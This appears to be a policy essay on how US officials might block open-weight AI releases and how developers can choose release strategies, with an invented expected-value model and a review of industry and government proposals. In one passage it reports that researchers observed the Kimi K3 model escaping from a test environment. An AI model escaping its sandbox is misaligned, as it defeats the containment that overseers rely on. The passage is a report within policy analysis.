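| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |
| August | The White House exempts American open models from review, and Z.ai releases GLM-5.3 |
| 15 October | No Chinese developer has joined the Entity List over distillation, and there is no general ban |
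| 20 November | A House report on Chinese models puts building an American alternative first among its recommendations |
| 1 December | Amazon publishes Ergo |

K3 and Ergo were both above Lambert's threshold, and K3 came out only 15 days after his forecast. On one widely used index, Lambert put Ergo at about 38 and GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in the low 30s. With about five weeks left, the government had not banned K3 or Ergo or delayed their release.

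Part of the forecast could still come true in a narrower form. Zhang (2026), relaying the Axios report in *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*, says some officials had tried to impose such bans even before K3. Congress is now working on limits that resemble the order Lambert expected. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, which would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The Senate's version of the next annual defence act would bar the Pentagon from using models by ten named Chinese developers, as well as models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, merging or distillation, which could include some American ones. Zhou thinks even narrow rules like these may lead contractors and regulated businesses to rely less on Chinese models.

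In its joint report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. The report recommends, among other things, finding out which models organisations are running and punishing illicit distillation. It does not propose a general ban under any of its main headings.

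Some Chinese releases have been delayed, though not in the way Lambert described. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation, and thought the Commerce Department's new rule on remote access to chips could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power. The US government can therefore slow open models without ordering anyone not to publish. But these measures restrict Chinese companies' access to chips and to American models, and don't stop an American laboratory from releasing what it trains.

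Lambert had also described how the forecast might fail. He urged American companies to publish an open model as capable as the Chinese ones, so that officials would stop treating open weights as a Chinese problem. He also called for a coalition to defend open models. Nvidia organised the open letter within weeks, and the new American models followed in the autumn. The letter and the models may not have swayed the administration, since it also wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

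Lambert thought an open model that clearly matched Mythos at hacking would trigger a ban. No public test had shown one by early December, so such a model may not exist yet. The administration's restraint so far is therefore only weak evidence of what it would do if an American laboratory announced that it was about to publish one.

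## How developers can choose a release policy under the threat of coercion

An American laboratory with a very capable new model does not know how the government will react when it decides whether to publish the weights. If it publishes quickly, no later order can undo the release, but the laboratory cannot withdraw the weights if it finds a serious fault. If it waits, it has time to test the model, but officials also have time to block the release.

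### Six release options

A developer can publish the weights immediately, start with hosted access, wait for rivals, restrict the model to vetted users, publish a weaker version, or keep the weights private permanently. The table shows which of five demands a government could still make under each policy: that the developer supply the model, change it, withhold it, withdraw it, or stop dealing with someone.

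| Option | What a government can still demand | Safety measures the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate open release | Very little for this model, though it can put pressure on the next one | Tests before release, and any safeguards in the weights |
| Staged release (hosted first, weights later) | All five, until the weights are public | Monitoring, patches and withdrawal, until the weights are public |
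| Delay until rivals match the model | Supply, changes or a longer delay | Full control during the wait, and less added risk afterwards |
| Access for vetted users | All five, including a say in who the users are | Identity checks, plus monitoring and withdrawal if the model stays hosted |
| Smaller or filtered open version | All five for the stronger private model | Full control of the private model, and an open one that can do less harm |
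| No open release | All five if the model is hosted, or supply and changes if it stays inside the company | All of them |

Thinking Machines chose an immediate open release for its first models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, in July 2026, but tested them first. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, four outside organisations looked for problems such as help with weapons, harm to vulnerable users and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned copies to obey harmful requests, and found them no more dangerous than open models already available for download. By releasing the models immediately, it gave up control of them before it could watch how the public used them. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) points out that the company may not publish its later models.

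Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in stages. The model came out on 5 August 2026 as a hosted model without downloadable weights, according to DataNorth AI's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*. Meta published the weights ten weeks later as Muse Spark Open. By then, the model had received additional safety training and met the thresholds in the company's own risk framework, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta also had a newer hosted model, Muse Spark 1.3, and would not say whether it would publish that model's weights, as Constantin reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In the ten weeks before Meta published the Muse Spark 1.2 weights, the government could have ordered it to change or withdraw the model, and Meta could have done either on its own if something had gone wrong.

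Moonshot offered Kimi K3 only as a hosted model for about ten days before releasing the weights, which is too short a time to learn much about misuse. Moonshot had run out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The open release solved that commercial problem by letting other companies serve those customers.

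Thinking Machines describes a slower release sequence for more dangerous models. Defenders would get access first so they could find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted groups could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers, and safety researchers could examine its internals. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. Hosted fine-tuning is a useful middle stage because it lets customers adapt the model while the provider can still monitor them and cut them off.

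The company has not yet decided what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next. Without those criteria, a government that dislikes open weights could press it to remain at the hosted stage indefinitely, and outsiders would not know whether the company was withholding the weights because of test results or political pressure.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS is the nearest example of waiting for rivals. OpenAI postponed the release in the summer of 2025, as VentureBeat reported, and its chief executive said the company needed more time for safety tests. According to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), OpenAI approved the model partly because it was less capable than the best closed models. One of these was OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out two days later. The article criticises this policy because it leaves everyone who needs the best models dependent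 on a few companies. Waiting also cannot work for every developer, since one of them has to publish first, and in 2026 that was usually a Chinese laboratory.

Vetted access suits a model that is useful to defenders but dangerous if anyone can use it. For this reason, Anthropic gave Mythos to a small group of trusted organisations through Project Glasswing. But officials can try to control a developer's list of approved users. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with separate approval for each customer, as Stan reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026).

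A developer could in principle also vet the people who receive its weights, but one dishonest recipient could leak them. The developer might still need export licences, because weights that only approved people can download may not count as published.

Meta has also published a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, while keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as the reasons for withholding Muse Wonder, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion weights and runs on a single graphics processor, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. *Position* (2025) argues that the law should require frontier laboratories to release small "analog" models, which outsiders could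 study in place of the large ones.

A small open model is enough for many users and researchers, but releasing one does not protect the developer's large model from coercion. For example, a defence ministry that wants Meta's best model will not accept the smaller Muse Glimmer as a substitute.

### An illustrative model of the decision

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can either publish the weights today or test it first. The following numbers are invented, and only show how the choice works:

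- The benefit of a release, B, is 10.
- The harm if the model proves dangerous, H, is 40.
- The chance that it is dangerous, p, is 0.1.
- The share of the benefit that remains after the delay for testing, d, is 0.95.
- The chance that the state blocks the release during testing is q.

If the developer publishes now, it gets the benefit but risks the harm:

B − pH = 10 − (0.1 × 40) = 6

If it tests first, it finds out whether the model is dangerous and withholds it if so. It therefore avoids the harm, but it gets the benefit only if the model is safe and the state has not blocked it:

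(1 − q) × d × (1 − p) × B = (1 − q) × 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 = (1 − q) × 8.55

With no risk of blocking, testing is worth 8.55 and publishing without testing is worth 6. The two options are equal when 1 − q = 6 / 8.55, so q is about 0.30. A developer that expects the government to block more than about 30% of releases, whether or not the models are dangerous, does better to publish without testing. The government's threat then makes a dangerous release more likely, because the developer skips a test that would have revealed the danger.

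This effect disappears if the government blocks only dangerous models. The developer would have withheld those anyway, so testing is worth 8.55 however strict the government is. A targeted block can even help a developer whose tests are unreliable. If its tests miss half of all dangerous models, testing first is worth about 7.1:

0.95 × [(0.9 × 10) + (0.05 × (10 − 40))] ≈ 7.1

A government that caught the models the developer missed would bring this back up to 8.55.

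This assumes that the developer cares about harm to other people. If it doesn't, publishing now is worth 10, while testing and then publishing regardless is worth 9.5 because of the delay, so the developer has no reason to test. A targeted block lowers the value of waiting to 8.55, because it would stop dangerous models that the developer was willing to publish. Such a developer needs another reason to test, such as a legal duty or liability. With these numbers, it would have to bear about 36% of the harm before testing was worthwhile, because 10 − (0.36 × 4) is roughly 8.55. Liability may not persuade a start-up to test if it would go bankrupt long before paying for a major disaster.

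The length of a block also matters. The formula assigns no value to a blocked model, which is reasonable for a long ban because interest in new open models fades within weeks. But the order against Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days. If a block removed only a further fifth of the model's value, testing first would be worth 6.84 even if the block were certain.

Slow testing can give a developer a reason to hurry even if the government never intervenes. If the delay removes a third of the benefit, testing first is worth only 6, the same as publishing now. A staged release reduces this loss because the hosted version can earn money and attract users while the tests continue.

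Rushing a release also helps only if it makes officials less likely to block it. If they watch a laboratory so closely that they are as likely to stop a rushed release as a careful one, the careful one is always better.

Nobody can measure q, but the events of 2026 give some idea of it. The US government has not blocked an American open-weight release, and Meta, Amazon and others published strong models in the autumn, so q is probably well below 0.3 for models like those. It could be much higher for an open model that matched Mythos at hacking, given what happened to Mythos. Chinese developers face a similar risk from their own government. According to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026), China's commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a possible ban on public release.

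The risk could also change suddenly. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander predicts that the government will tolerate open weights until criminals use them for a damaging attack, and will then panic and ban them. If he is right, one developer's careless release could raise q for all the others, and a developer has a reason to publish early if it expects an attack soon.

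### Publication as a commitment

In game theory, a commitment is a move that removes one of a player's own options in order to change what others do. For example, an army might burn the bridge behind it to show the enemy that it can't retreat. Publishing weights has a similar effect, because the developer can't withdraw the model afterward. If officials know this, they gain nothing by threatening the developer to make it do so, although they may still punish it as a warning to others.

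A commitment to release weights takes effect only when the weights are public. A developer that announces the date in advance tells officials how long they have to act. Moonshot could keep to its date for K3 because the threats of sanctions came from a foreign government. An American developer that named a date might receive an export-control letter the day before the release.

Publishing a model's weights protects a developer that mainly fears an order to shut the model down, but not one that fears its government will use the model for surveillance.

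The drawback of the commitment is that the developer cannot correct its own mistakes. MacCarthy notes that cybersecurity researchers reported K3 escaping from a test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. If the researchers had found a downloaded copy doing something much worse, Moonshot could only have issued a warning and released a better version.

The commitment therefore carries the least risk for a model whose dangers are small and well understood, which a government also has the least reason to block. If a model has serious hacking or biological abilities, a government is more likely to intervene, and an irreversible mistake would do more harm. A developer in that position should worry more about its own test results than about releasing the model before a government order can block it.

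### Smaller measures

A developer that keeps some models hosted has easier ways to prepare for government pressure, such as publishing rules for handling government requests. It could promise to act only on written orders that cite a law, to have a lawyer review each one, and to disclose informal requests. Google began publishing counts of government demands for users' data in 2010, and OpenAI and Anthropic now publish similar figures. But these counts do not cover requests to delay, restrict or retrain a model. OpenAI acknowledged the request over GPT-5.6, but no published rule required it to.

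Developers with such rules would still have to obey a valid order, but officials would find it harder to get the same result with a phone call. A written demand also gives a judge something to review.

Notice to users also matters, because they may want to move their work elsewhere or go to court. Legion LegalTech could sue over the June order because Anthropic had announced it. Giving notice is harder when an order is secret. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the government could stop Twitter from publishing the exact number of national-security demands it had received. Some companies have used a "warrant canary", a regular statement that they have received no secret orders, which they stop publishing when they get one. Reddit dropped its canary in 2016. A developer could regularly state that no government has made it alter a model, though courts have not settled whether the government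 could force it to keep publishing the statement after it became false.

A developer that releases open weights can publish a digital fingerprint of each file so that users can check that a copy from another site matches the original. Users can't tell from the fingerprint whether officials influenced a later version, but if they suspect this, they can keep the earlier one and verify that nobody has tampered with it.

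A legal reserve is most useful in the first few days after the government acts, because an export-control letter takes effect immediately. A laboratory that already has a specialist lawyer and a draft request for a restraining order could reach a judge within days. Small laboratories could share the cost through a joint fund. However, a reserve would not make up for losing customers on the scale that Anthropic expected.

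A developer can also share control of its releases, so that pressure on one organisation is not enough to stop them. The foundation that maintains RISC-V, an open standard for chip design, moved from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about American trade restrictions. An international group of over a thousand researchers developed the open model BLOOM, trained it on a French public supercomputer and released it in 2022. An American order would have bound the group's American members but not its French ones.

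An existing American laboratory would find this harder, because sending its private weights to a foreign partner could require an export licence. Partners with a veto could also delay an urgent safety fix. American companies have formed alliances to defend open models, but these do not give members shared control of the models. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 37 companies launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 to promote open models for purposes such as finding security flaws.

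### Proposals for government policy

Developers' choices also depend on what the government does. The companies that signed the industry letter of July 2026 want the government to avoid "premature restrictions", and doing so would in effect keep q low. Cybersecurity Dive initially counted 76 signatory companies. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 235 by 2 August and credits Microsoft with steering the project.

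The August copy of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to the open-source software that supports most of the internet. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and let customers avoid dependence on one supplier. They admit that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They respond that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses. They want the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They do not propose a level of danger above which a developer should keep its weights private.

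Dario Amodei responded on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He agreed with much of the letter, including its claims about competition and customers' control, but disputed the assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones.

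Amodei is right that tests are a better basis for this decision than a general claim about defenders. Accurate compulsory tests would also come close to the targeted block in the model above, but current tests are often inaccurate, and inaccurate tests would block safe models too. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, argues that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Anthropic would benefit if its open rivals had to wait, but this does not make Amodei's argument about biology wrong.

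MacCarthy would go further and ban models that failed their tests. He rejects the objection that only law-abiding people would obey, comparing it to the argument that only outlaws would have guns if guns were illegal. He thinks a ban enforced through hosting sites and cloud companies would push dangerous models underground, where ordinary users would avoid them. That is plausible, but a ban is least likely to deter the people most worth stopping. Alexander opposes campaigning for a ban in advance. He expects supporters of open weights to win, and thinks AI safety advocates should save their influence for dangers that give no warning. His approach depends on the first serious attack being small enough to learn from.

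*Beyond the Binary* proposes a middle course, a tiered approach that would allow more openness for models shown to be safe and restrict access where there were credible threats. Publishing the tiers would also help a developer estimate q, because the developer could see in advance which results would lead to a block.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a safe harbour from antitrust law for closed laboratories that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competitors. Laboratories want to cooperate against security threats and distillation but fear that the authorities will treat this as collusion. Felstead (2025) similarly argues that antitrust risk may discourage joint safety tests and information sharing. The safe harbour would not protect laboratories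 from lawsuits over the misuse of their models.

A schedule would let businesses plan around American models, whose releases are now irregular. The evaluation would come before publication, so the developer would not have to choose between testing and meeting its commitment. But laboratories want antitrust protection partly to stop competitors from copying their models, and publishing weights makes copying much easier. Unless the law defined "capable" strictly, they would probably offer models too old or too small for copying to hurt them. The government could also withdraw the safe harbour from a laboratory that displeased it, and the safe harbour alone would not stop officials from using export controls against a scheduled release.

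Hedlin wants the government to pay for safer American open models through an advance market commitment. It would pay only for finished models that met its standards of performance and safety, and would not take a stake in the companies. He also proposes that federal agencies that need to customise models or run them on their own machines should prefer secure American open models when buying. He suggests that closed laboratories sell distillation rights, so that American open-weight developers could legally train on the closed models' answers.

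He argues that the United States is well placed to develop better safeguards because it has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and many of the leading safety researchers. It could then share those safeguards with China, as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. He also thinks the two countries would agree on safety standards more easily if both published frontier models, because each would be accepting similar limits. If only China published them, Beijing might see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese industry.

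The argument about negotiations is convincing, but the safety plan depends on safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and nobody has yet shown that such safeguards work in a frontier model. Until someone does, a prize for performance could hasten the dangerous open release that officials fear. Hedlin's scheme would avoid this only if payment strictly required meeting the safety standard and testers assessed the model after trying to remove its safeguards. The government would also need to promise to allow publication of any model that met the standard. Otherwise, it could forbid the release of a model that a laboratory had spent years building for the prize.
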